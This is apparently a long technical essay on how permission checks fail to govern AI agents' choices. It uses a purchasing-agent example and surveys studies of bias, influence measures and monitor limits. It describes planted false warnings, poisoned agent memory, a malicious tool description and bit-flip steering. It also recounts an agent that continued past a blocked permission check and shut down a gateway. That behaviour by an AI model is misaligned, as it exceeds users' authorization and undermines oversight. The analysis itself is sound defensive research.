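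The correct reasoner could instead be someone who knows only what the agent has read. Then the false claim changes the right answer, and an agent that believes D's lie keeps its judgment integrity. Qu and colleagues refer to a "ground-truth answer", which suggests a reasoner who knows the facts. But then no agent can ensure its judgment integrity just by reasoning well about what it has read.

Many tasks also have no single right answer. Two competent buyers could disagree about whether delivery by Friday is worth an extra $900. Unless the company writes down how much speed is worth, nobody can say whether a sentence about speed should have changed the order.

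A test can disprove judgment integrity by finding one irrelevant sentence that changes the order, but no number of successful tests can prove it. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible additions of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to try.

Suppose the company adds 1,000 irrelevant sentences to D's note, one at a time, and the agent picks A every time. If the company drew those sentences at random from suppliers' ordinary sales talk, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such sentences would change the order. This estimate is useful for honest suppliers, but it doesn't cover a sentence that D found by trying variations until one worked.

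Qu and colleagues anticipate the objections that judgment integrity is too vague and too strong. They concede that judgment is harder to formalize than tool calls, but say this is a reason to name the gap. They also note that formal verification sets a standard of correctness for whole programs, even though current methods struggle with large ones. That seems a fair defense of judgment integrity as a target, but it doesn't give the purchasing company a ready-made control.

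### The constant choice

Judgment integrity shares noninterference's blind spot for a program that always orders from D:

```
def choose_supplier(quotes, notes):
    return "D"
```

Adding text to a note never changes the answer, so the program has judgment integrity as well as noninterference. The suppliers' text can lead to only one outcome, so it has log₂ 1, or zero, bits of influence. Over 20 orders, the company still pays $18,000 more than it would have paid A.

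A slightly more sophisticated program could read the quotes and pick the highest price. It has judgment integrity too, because irrelevant text doesn't alter the prices. Once the company endorses the prices as trusted data, the program also satisfies noninterference. Supplier A could then win the order by raising its price to $10,000.

Qu and colleagues' verbal description requires decisions to derive from "user-aligned objectives", which would rule out both programs. But their formula compares the agent only with itself, so an agent that is consistently wrong passes. Their claim that the four properties are jointly sufficient concerns the ways an adversary can corrupt an agent, and both programs can go wrong without one.

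Nobody would write either program on purpose, but language models have leanings that nobody wrote down, and rules on information flow don't reach those.

### Shopping without an attacker

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store that displays eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick something that would suit a typical person. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges.

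All three models favored the top row. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect.

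Newer models have a different kind of leaning. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each agent searched the web and chose from up to ten results. A separate model, which didn't receive the names of the websites, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues presented every list in all its rotations to cancel out position effects.

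Every model preferred some websites and avoided others, even among results that met the same requirements. All 12 preferred Walmart, and half avoided Expedia. Song and colleagues then looked at pairs of results in which one met an extra requirement, and counted the cases where the agent chose only one of the two. These are the medians:

| Worse result comes from | Better result comes from | Agent picks the worse result |
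|---|---|---|
| A preferred site | An avoided site | 68% |
| A neutral site | A neutral site | 19% |
| An avoided site | A preferred site | 2% |

Swapping the labels while keeping the titles and content fixed also changed the agents' choices, so the site's name alone affected them. It is less clear whether it should have. The users in these tests had listed what they wanted and hadn't included a preference for certain shops, although a person might reasonably give up one feature to buy from a shop that handles returns better.

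*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it without waiting to compare it with another. A supplier could exploit this by answering quickly, but the agents behaved this way even when no supplier was exploiting it.

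### Hiring and lending without an attacker

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a method economists developed to test human employers. They created pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone screen.

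GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names over Black names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favored women.

Asking a model a different question can produce the opposite leaning. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the gender and ethnic background they suggested but not the qualifications. They asked five models to estimate a salary, both as a recruiter and as a senior hiring expert. The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that gap came from descriptive words the researchers had deliberately added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. So a company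 that tested its model only on interview invitations could miss a leaning in the salaries the model suggests.

A model's bias may have nothing to do with the groups that discrimination law protects. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had models rewrite 2,245 human résumés and judge the results. Most of the models favored their own versions over the originals, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference but didn't remove it.

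The largest gaps appeared in lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighborhoods with large minority populations. They paired each with a copy that placed the same applicant in a mostly White neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models then approved or denied each version.

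Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. The fourth, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at almost the same rate. But when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version, which would give that applicant more to fix before reapplying.

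These were small models, and the prompt stated each neighborhood's minority percentage, so a lender using a stronger model with a more careful prompt might get a smaller gap. But prompts against bias didn't reliably help, even one that told the model not to let the neighborhood influence its decision.

Deleting the two neighborhood fields would have worked, because nothing else differed between the versions and the models ran without randomness. That is a kind of flow rule, but it wouldn't have followed from integrity labels, because the neighborhood figures came from government surveys and a lender would label them trusted. Nor would a label distinguish an applicant's name from the rest of the résumé, since all of it is untrusted. Someone first has to decide that the name or the neighborhood shouldn't count. Deleting a field also wouldn't remove a model's preference for its own writing style,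 because that preference isn't in a field.

### Comparing a decision with a stated criterion

The most direct check compares a decision with a written company rule. Allouah and colleagues did this on test pages with exactly one right answer. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. The purchasing company could likewise record all four quotes beside each order and flag any order above the lowest quote. An employee would then ask why the agent paid more.

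Such a check works best when the criterion is a number. If the instruction is to buy from the "best" supplier, someone has to judge quality, and the company may want to use another model for that.

The second model can be biased too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews evidence that the order of the answers, appeals to authority and earlier scores sway model judges, and that models favor their own outputs. Asking the judge narrow questions and giving it less information seem to help. In Song and colleagues' study, the judge only decided whether each result met each requirement, without seeing the website's name. It agreed with human labelers about as well as they agreed with one another.

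### Auditing many decisions

Some faults appear only when a company looks at many decisions together. Suppose an agent screens 200 job applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and it may invite anyone it likes to an interview. It invites 50 people from one group and 30 from the other:

```
50 / 100 = 0.50
30 / 100 = 0.30
0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6
```

The second group's rate is 0.6 times the first group's. The permission log contains the 80 permitted invitations but may not record the 120 rejections, because an agent can reject someone by doing nothing, which a permission system always allows.

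The US government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

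Chance is a poor explanation for the ratio of 0.6, because handing out the 80 invitations at random among the 200 applicants would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If each group had only ten applicants, with five invited from one and three from the other, the ratio would be the same, but random invitations would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time.

The groups might also differ in some way that matters for the job. Suppose the job requires a license, and the agent invited only people who have one:

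| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants with a license | 60 | 36 |
| Invited | 50 | 30 |
| Invited, as a share of those with a license | 83% | 83% |

Among people with a license, the agent invited both groups at the same rate. The ratio is still 0.6, but the question is now whether the job needs the license. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

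Paired tests like Gao and colleagues' avoid this difficulty because the two candidates differ only in name. Only pairs in which the candidates get different answers show a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo invited only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of all pairs. If the names had no systematic effect, the split should have been close to even.

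That is strong evidence about the model but weak evidence about any one applicant. Changing the name changed the answer in all 953 pairs, but 510 of the changes went in one direction and 443 in the other. Some of these reversals probably happened because the decision was so close that almost any edit would have tipped it. The data don't identify which changes reflect the model's general leaning. Keita and colleagues likewise found that the gap for a single résumé could go either way, although the average favored men.

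A rejected applicant can't use a ratio of 0.6 between two groups' invitation rates to prove that the agent rejected them because of their group. An employer can't use a ratio of 1.0 to prove that the agent treated the applicant properly, because an agent that invited people by lottery would also have equal rates on average, and one that made different mistakes about each group might too.

The employer can learn more about one case by running it again with only the name changed. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a changed answer means the name made the difference in that case. If the answer stays the same, something else in the résumé, such as membership in a society for Black engineers, might still have signaled the applicant's background.

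An audit also goes out of date when the model changes. Allouah and colleagues found that after an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the top row instead of the bottom row. An audit of past decisions also comes too late to help the people those decisions affected, so the employer would do better to run paired tests before it uses a new model.

### Leaving some choices to people

A company can also have the agent prepare a decision and let a person make it. *Magentic Marketplace* suggests this for high-stakes transactions. Asking about every purchase would wear people out, so the company has to decide when the agent should ask.

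Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested whether models can make that choice themselves in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They described purchases of clothes and hotel rooms, and varied the evidence about the product, the price, the return policy and the time pressure. Fifteen people imagined being the shopper and chose among three levels: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. Most of their judgments were "confirm first".

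The 16 models often went further than the people would have allowed. Some bought the product even after reporting that they had no evidence on the point the shopper cared about. The people also disagreed with one another, so no single rule would have suited them all. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79, but what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels.

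Asking a person to choose helps only if they can see the options. An employee asked "Order from D for $9,900?" has no reason to refuse, but would have an obvious reason to ask questions if the prompt listed all four quotes. People also have biases. In a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, which Keita and colleagues cite, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

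### The effect-checkers' reply

Those who would check only effects can accept these findings and still object that nobody can guarantee a check on decisions. Whether an output is correct or a policy is appropriate is a semantic question, because the answer depends on how it relates to the outside world. McCann extends the argument from Rice's theorem and concludes that no algorithm can answer such questions in every case.

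McCann argues that judging outputs one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can write a formal definition of "harmful" or "factually correct" that covers all of natural language. Any filter will make mistakes, so attackers will look for them. McCann leaves bias and fairness to other mechanisms, which can work alongside checks on effects.

The objection is sound against the claim that a model judge will catch every bad decision, but it is weaker against the other checks. Comparing an order with the lowest quote and dividing 0.30 by 0.50 are both arithmetic, though someone must use judgment to choose the comparison and decide what to do about the result. An audit can also be useful without a guarantee. If the purchasing company found 20 orders from D in its records, alongside 60 cheaper quotes, it would have good reason to investigate.

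## How much harm permitted choices can do

Checks that leave permitted work unchanged do so even when that work is harmful. McCann's transparency theorem implies that when every check passes, the checks don't reduce the agent's power to choose among permitted effects or an outsider's power to influence that choice.

This inference applies only to runs in which every check passes. A refusal removes an option, which limits the damage if that option was a harmful one. For example, the rule against orders more than 5% above the lowest quote excludes C and D.

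Refusals can also do harm. In McCann's model, a refusal leads to an endless loop, which sacrifices liveness, the guarantee that work eventually finishes, for safety. Suppose D's note can't win D the order but persuades the agent to request a payment to an unknown account. The check blocks the payment, and the agent never orders the part. If the agent received an error message instead of entering the loop, it could try something else.

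The harm that permitted choices can do depends on how much worse the bad options are than the good ones, and on how easily somebody can change which one the agent chooses. Most measures from security research start with a simpler quantity, the number of options.

### Counting outcomes

In 2009, James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song proposed a way to measure how much influence an attacker has over a program. Hold fixed everything that the attacker doesn't control, consider every input the attacker could supply, and count the different outcomes. The *influence capacity* is the base-2 logarithm of that count, in bits:

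```
capacity = log2(number of different outcomes the input can bring about)
```

An input that can only turn a "no" into a "yes" has a capacity of 1 bit, while one that can send an order to any of four suppliers has a capacity of 2 bits.

An agent's permitted set puts an upper limit on capacity. With five options, including no order, nobody's note can have a capacity above log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per order. Testing gives a lower limit. If the company tries 1,000 different notes, and the agent orders from A after some and from D after others, the capacity is at least 1 bit per order.

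*NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) uses the same kind of testing to find leaks of secrets in ordinary software. It runs a program on many generated inputs, counts the public outputs that differ only because of the secret, and reports the logarithm of that count as a lower limit on how much leaks. It found every known leak in 14 programs, the largest of which has 278,000 lines of code.

The tool also estimates an average, which can be much lower than the worst case. In one of their examples, a function reveals 2 bits of a secret when a public number is divisible by four, and nothing otherwise. The worst case is 2 bits, but the average over all public numbers is half a bit. Similarly, a supplier's note might have no effect in most weeks but a decisive one when two quotes are close.

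Exact figures are hard to compute for programs in general. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, proved that even deciding which of two simple, loop-free programs leaks more is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. Checking such a program for noninterference is easier, because two runs are enough to show a violation. The difficulty of computing exact figures matters less for the purchasing agent, which has so few options. If the company's tests produce all five outcomes, the lower and upper limits are equal and the capacity is exactly log₂ 5.

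### Leakage, contamination and suppression

Measures of influence descend from measures of leakage, which describe how much a program's public output reveals about a secret. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, carried them over to untrusted data. They define *contamination* as the amount that a user learns about untrusted inputs by observing the trusted inputs and outputs:

```
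contamination = I(untrusted input ; trusted output | trusted input)
```

Here I is mutual information, which GIF also uses. If the company sees an order go to D, contamination measures how much the company learns from the order about what D wrote. Clarkson and Schneider equate the 2009 count with contamination in a single run if the program is deterministic and the attacker controls every input that isn't fixed.

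They found that contamination misses a second kind of damage, which they call *suppression*. It measures how much information about the correct output the program loses. Suppose an agent has to name the best supplier each week:

- If it names the right one but adds D's slogan, the output has contamination and no suppression.
- If it sometimes replaces the right name with a random one, the output has suppression and no contamination, because no outsider had any influence.
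- If D's note changes the name, the output has both.

If the best supplier varies from week to week, suppression catches the program that always orders from D, because its answer carries no information about which supplier is best. But suppression also misses some harm. Clarkson and Schneider count information as preserved if a knowledgeable user could recover the correct output from the actual one. With only two suppliers, an agent that reliably picked the worse one would therefore have no suppression, since anyone who knew its habit could work out the right answer, but the company would still lose money on every order.

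Smith (2009) raised a related complaint about leakage in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. Smith argued that the number of bits a theory assigns to a leak should help to calculate a limit on the resulting threat. The standard measures, which are based on mutual information, don't give a good limit on the threat considered in that paper, which is that an attacker guesses the secret in one try.

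Two small programs illustrate the problem. Both read a secret number from 0 to 65,535, with every value equally likely. The first prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second prints the remainder after dividing the secret by 8.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage by mutual information | 2.2 bits | 3 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 8,192 |
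| Number of different outputs | 8,193 | 8 |
| log₂ of that number | 13 bits | 3 bits |

The second program is worse by mutual information, although the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Smith proposed a measure based on *min-entropy* that compares the attacker's chance of guessing the secret before and after seeing the output. For deterministic programs and equally likely secrets, it gives the same result as counting the outputs.

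So the count is a good guide to at least one threat, because every correct guess is worth the same to the attacker. By contrast, the company overpays by $200 when it orders from B and by $900 when it orders from D.

### Twenty orders and one contract

An agent that chooses among four suppliers can encode 2 bits in each order. Over 20 orders, it could produce 4²⁰ different sequences, about 1.1 trillion, or 40 bits. If it may also skip orders, there are 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion, or 46 bits.

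Only one of the 1.1 trillion sequences, the one in which every order goes to D, costs the full $18,000 more than always buying from A. If the agent picked suppliers at random, it would overpay by an average of $400 per order, or $8,000 over the year.

The 40 bits are an upper limit on what the suppliers can control. Clarkson and Schneider show that adding up the bits from separate runs overstates the total when every run uses the same untrusted input. If D writes one note in January and the agent responds to it the same way all year, all 20 orders go to the same supplier, so the note determines only which of four sequences occurs. That is 2 bits, but one of the four sequences is the one that costs $18,000.

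The same thing shows up when the company changes the list of permitted suppliers:

| Suppliers the agent may use | Bits per order | Bits over 20 orders | Highest possible overpayment in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2 | 40 | $18,000 |
| A and B | 1 | 20 | $4,000 |
| A and D | 1 | 20 | $18,000 |
| D only | 0 | 0 | $18,000 |

Removing either B and C or C and D halves the capacity, but only removing C and D lowers the highest possible loss, which falls by 78%.

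Suppose the company lets another agent decide whether to sign a $500,000 contract for new machines. The decision is a single yes or no, so its capacity is 1 bit. If the machines are useless, a "yes" can waste the whole $500,000, nearly 28 times the most that the purchasing agent can lose with its 40 bits.

Capacity therefore depends on how many options an agent has, not on how much damage they could do. An agent with low capacity isn't necessarily safe, and a company that tried to reduce its bits could easily focus on the wrong decisions.

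### Weighing outcomes by what they cost

Software engineers face the same problem when they decide which bugs to fix first. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) gives an example of two bugs in one small program. Both let an attacker make the program copy more data into a 256-byte area of memory than it can hold, and choose among 40 possible sizes. By the 2009 measure, each bug gives the attacker log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits.

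With the first bug, all 40 sizes are close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, so the program always crashes. The second bug is more urgent because its sizes run from 257 to 296 bytes, which lets the attacker overwrite up to 40 bytes of neighboring memory and possibly take control of the program.

Lacombe and Bardin propose looking at the values themselves, which they call the *domain of control*. An attacker has *weak control* over a value if they can change it, and *strong control* if they can make it anything. D has weak control over the order if at least one note can change the supplier, and strong control if D can bring about every outcome, including no order. To rank bugs, they give each reachable value a threat level and add up the levels.

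Their approach can distinguish real vulnerabilities that a plain count treats as equal, and it exposed a mistake in an earlier human assessment of one. But it needs a logical formula describing how the program computes the value, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model reading a supplier's note.

The largest possible loss also matters more than the sum, because an attacker gets only one outcome per order. With overpayments as weights, the four suppliers score 0 + 200 + 500 + 900 = 1,600. If the company instead had one cheap supplier and ten others that each charged $200 more, the score would be 2,000, even though the company could lose no more than $200 on any order.

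A more general tool comes from research on leaks. In 2012, Mário Alvim, Kostas Chatzikokolakis, Catuscia Palamidessi and Geoffrey Smith introduced *gain functions*. A gain function g(w, x) states how much an attacker gains by taking action w when the secret is x. Before seeing any output, the attacker's best expected gain is

```
V = max over w of   Σx p(x) · g(w, x)
```

where p(x) is the probability that the secret is x. The attacker then sees the program's output, updates the probabilities and picks the best action again. The leakage is the resulting rise in expected gain.

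If g is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, this is Smith's one-guess threat. Other choices of g can represent what the secret is worth. Suppose one program reveals the four-digit code to a petty-cash box and another reveals the four-digit code to a vault. Each leaks about 13.3 bits, but a gain function that weights guesses by the value of the contents gives very different results for the two programs.

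Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues measure the rise both as a difference and as a ratio in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. The difference is the natural choice for a company that wants to know how much money it could lose.

Gain functions were designed for secrets, but the weighting carries over to steering. Let L(y, x) be what the company loses by choosing option y, compared with the best option, when the true situation is x. Let y(n) be the agent's choice after reading note n, and y₀ its choice without a note. The most that a note can cost the company is

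```
steering loss = max over n of   L(y(n), x) − L(y₀, x)
```

This cannot exceed the gap between the worst and the best permitted option. It is zero for an agent that always orders from D, because the formula counts only the harm that the note adds. The company can measure the harm from the agent's own bad habits separately, as L(y₀, x).

The true situation x matters because the best supplier isn't always the cheapest. Suppose missing a Friday delivery costs the company $20,000 in lost production. Its losses compared with the best choice are then:

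| | Everyone can deliver by Friday | Only D can deliver by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Order from A | $0 | $19,100 |
| Order from D | $900 | $0 |

The company can use this table to decide whether to ban D. Suppose one of the 20 orders falls in a week when only D can deliver. With a ban, the company loses $19,100 in that week. Without one, it loses 19 × $900, or $17,100, even if D's notes win every order. So the ban costs more than the attack it prevents, unless a missed Friday costs less than $18,000. Sending every order from D to an employee for approval could avoid most of both losses, if the employee has time to check the delivery dates.

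Filling in the table is difficult. A purchasing manager can probably estimate the cost of a late part, but a bad hire or a report that leaves out an important fact is much harder to put a figure on. The attacker's gain may also differ from the company's loss. D gains its profit on the sale, while a competitor who wants to stop the production line gains most when the agent orders nothing.

### Warnings that stop an agent

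No permission system can refuse inaction. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured how often a false warning brings it about.

The experiment used AgentAbstain, a benchmark of paired tasks in which the agent should act in one version and has a real reason to hold back in the other. Xiao took versions in which the agent should act and added a made-up compliance warning to low-trust text, such as a document or a note. The official records still showed that the action was fine. The agent could come across the warning in 51 tasks, spread over about 21 simulated workplaces.

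Xiao ran each task with and without the warning and counted the cases where the agent succeeded without it but failed with it. In a second set of runs, Xiao added an instruction to put caution first, a safety measure a company might well adopt.

| Model | Stopped by the warning, ordinary prompt | Stopped by the warning, cautious prompt | Completed without the warning, ordinary / cautious prompt |
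|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% / 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% / 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% / 96% |

The cautious prompt made all three models easier to stop. Gemini 3 Flash went from the most resistant to the least, but its performance on tasks without a warning stayed at 96%. A company that tested the new prompt only on those tasks would have missed the change.

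Each condition had only one run per task, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with the warning. With the cautious prompt, GPT-5.4 failed 29% of the tasks that contained no warning. If those failures were random, about 21% of tasks would succeed in one run and fail in another, which is half of the 41.2%. The same calculation gives about 4% for Gemini 3 Flash, so chance can't explain its 86.3%. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may react differently.

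Xiao also tried a defense. The agent received labels stating how trustworthy each piece of text was, along with instructions to check any warning against official records before holding back. On 15 document tasks, it raised the share that the agents completed despite a false warning:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt | Labels and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
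| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

The experimenter supplied the labels, so a real company would first need a reliable way to produce them. Faking the labels had little effect in these tasks because the agents could still check the official record. The defense would protect the purchasing company less if D's note claimed that A's part had a safety defect and the company had no record to confirm or refute this.

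A false warning can also outlast the text that contained it. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people control through chat apps and that can run commands on their computers. In one demonstration, they planted a made-up rule in the agent's long-term memory to reject anything that mentioned the programming language C++. In a later session, the agent refused a harmless request for a simple C++ program. If the purchasing agent stored a false rule against supplier A, that single note could benefit D for the rest of the year.

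### Documents, tools and products

Xiao ran a smaller test with a real restriction, using seven document tasks in which a litigation hold meant the agent should not do what the user had asked. One version stated the hold as an explicit warning, and the other described it in neutral, factual terms. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven tasks when given the warning and in none when given the neutral description. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the neutral description. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 43% and 14%.

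So wording could change what the agent did with a document even when the facts stayed the same. But the comparison covered just seven tasks, and only DeepSeek's result was statistically significant. The pattern was also inconsistent when Xiao repeated the comparison on publishing tasks, where DeepSeek showed no difference.

Agents also choose among tools that appear to do the same job. In another of Deng and colleagues' demonstrations, OpenClaw had a legitimate weather tool and a malicious one whose description gave it a higher priority. When a user asked about the weather, OpenClaw used the malicious tool, which returned what the attacker wanted. A tool's description can therefore determine which tool an agent uses, though a single demonstration doesn't show how often the trick would work.

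Permission systems have trouble with this because both tools may have the same rights. For example, their MCP annotations could be identical.

The agent's answer may also look the same whichever tool it uses. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that sends its searches to one retail platform instead of another and still recommends the same product. The user notices nothing, but one platform gains the traffic and learns what the user is looking for.

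In their own experiments, the researchers steered product choices by physically disturbing computer memory to change some of the numbers inside the model. When a trigger word was present, six small open models on a simulated shopping site recommended the researchers' chosen brand 93% to 99% of the time. The steering didn't come from outside text, so these results can't be used to estimate the effect of a supplier's note. They do show how completely a purchase can change while every step remains an ordinary product recommendation.

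### The OpenClaw outage

Deng and colleagues also describe a case without an attacker. A user told OpenClaw about a suspicious visitor to a server and asked it to eliminate the risk completely, as soon as possible and without asking for confirmation. According to the session logs, the agent then did the following:

1. It listed the server's network connections and picked out two suspicious addresses.
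2. It found that the gateway, the program through which the user reaches the agent, didn't require a login and was open to the internet.
3. It tried to block the two addresses, but the firewall software wasn't installed.
4. It tried to change the gateway's settings to require a login and accept only local connections. A permission check blocked the edit because the file was outside the agent's working folder.
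5. It tried to restart the gateway through the system's service manager, which couldn't find it.
6. It shut the gateway down directly and tried to start it again by hand.

The gateway didn't come back online, and the user lost access to the agent's web interface. Deng and colleagues note that each step looked like a reasonable way to reduce the risk, but the whole sequence went beyond what the user had authorized. The user might be partly to blame, because they had asked the agent to eliminate the risk completely and had waived confirmation.

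In step 4, the check worked as intended and stopped the agent from saving the new settings to the file. Restarting the gateway would have made sense as a way to apply those settings, but without them a restart presumably had little benefit and put a working service at risk. The agent continued with its plan anyway and shut down the gateway.

A company could forbid the agent from stopping the gateway, and Deng and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation for such steps. That would have prevented this outage. It would also interrupt an administrator who uses the agent to restart services every day, and it works only if somebody thought of the gateway beforehand.

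### Measuring the losses

These experiments show that outside text and vague instructions can change what an agent does within its permissions, but they don't measure how much harm this does. Xiao counts a failed task the same whether the task was to publish a note or approve a payment. Zingrillo and colleagues don't count overpriced orders from approved suppliers in their branch-steering tests.

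For the purchasing agent, the expected loss is easy to write down. If a note from D moves an order from A to D with probability p, the company loses

```
20 × p × $900 = $18,000 × p     per year
```

If D's notes work 5% of the time, the expected loss on the agent's 20 orders is $900, which many companies would accept to avoid comparing quotes. At 50%, it is $9,000. A 1% chance of wrongly signing the $500,000 contract adds an expected loss of $5,000, which is more than the agent would lose on the 20 orders if the notes worked 25% of the time.

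To find p, researchers would have to run agents with the permissions that companies actually grant. The agents would handle the same purchases with and without the suppliers' notes, and the researchers would know in advance which supplier was best for each purchase. They would calculate the financial loss from each outcome relative to that best choice, including orders the agent never placed. They would also repeat the runs without notes to measure losses from the models' own biases and random errors, which should be counted separately.

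If notes change about 5% of orders, such a study would need roughly 450 test purchases to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. The result would apply only to the kinds of notes tested, and a supplier who kept experimenting might find notes that change more orders than the average one.

Large decisions need a different approach, because a company signs too few $500,000 contracts to learn from its own record how often an agent gets them wrong. The company can instead list the most expensive effects each agent is permitted to cause on its own, along with the most expensive omissions, and decide whether it could afford them.

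## Whether a runtime check can enforce rules on decisions

Suppose the purchasing company tries to prevent losses from steered orders with a rule that a supplier's note must never influence which supplier gets an order. It wants a program to enforce the rule before any money goes out. The usual tool is an *execution monitor*, a program that watches a single run and stops it before a forbidden step. AWS's gateway and Codex's sandbox both work roughly this way.

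A monitor can enforce the $10,000 limit, but it can't enforce this rule about notes exactly. A theorem in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why.

### What a monitor can enforce

The theorem covers monitors that use only the steps a program has taken so far. It does not cover compilers, because they analyze the program's code and can work out what the program would do in other circumstances.

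Schneider treats a policy as a test on the set of all runs that a program can produce. A monitor can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each run separately, so a program complies if and only if every one of its runs passes.
2. Once a run has failed, no later step can make it pass.
3. Every run that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a *safety property*. It forbids some bad event, and any run that breaks it has an identifiable step where that event happened. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send a message.

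The spending limit is a safety property too. "The agent eventually orders the part" isn't one, because however long the agent has waited, it might still order later. The company could make it a safety property by adding a deadline, such as noon on Wednesday. But a monitor that can only stop the agent couldn't enforce the deadline, because stopping the agent doesn't order the part. Schneider notes that a rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but that not all safety properties are enforceable.

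### Two innocent logs

The rule about notes fails the condition that a policy must judge each run separately. Here are two purchasing logs from days when all four suppliers quoted their usual prices:

```
Log 1   D's note: "Urgent: our prices rise on Monday."
        Order: supplier D, $9,900

Log 2   D's note: "Thank you for your business."
        Order: supplier A, $9,000
```

A program that always orders from D could have produced log 1, and a program that always orders from A could have produced log 2. The note doesn't affect the orders in either program, so a test that checks each run separately has to pass both logs. But the four-line program from earlier, which orders from D if the note contains "urgent", can produce both logs, so the test would have to pass it too, even though the note determines every order.

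McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) makes a related argument about systems that can respond to the same input in several ways. Suppose an agent might order from any of the four suppliers, whatever the note says. If we then remove every possible run except those where it orders from D when the note is urgent and from A when it isn't, each remaining run was acceptable before, but D now controls the orders. Removing runs can't break a rule that judges each run separately, so the rule against this kind of control can't be one.

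Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such rules *hyperproperties* and develop a theory of them. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by all the runs it can produce, whereas an ordinary property is a set of permitted runs. They call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if k runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. Noninterference for deterministic programs is 2-safety, and logs 1 and 2 are the kind of pair that demonstrates a violation.

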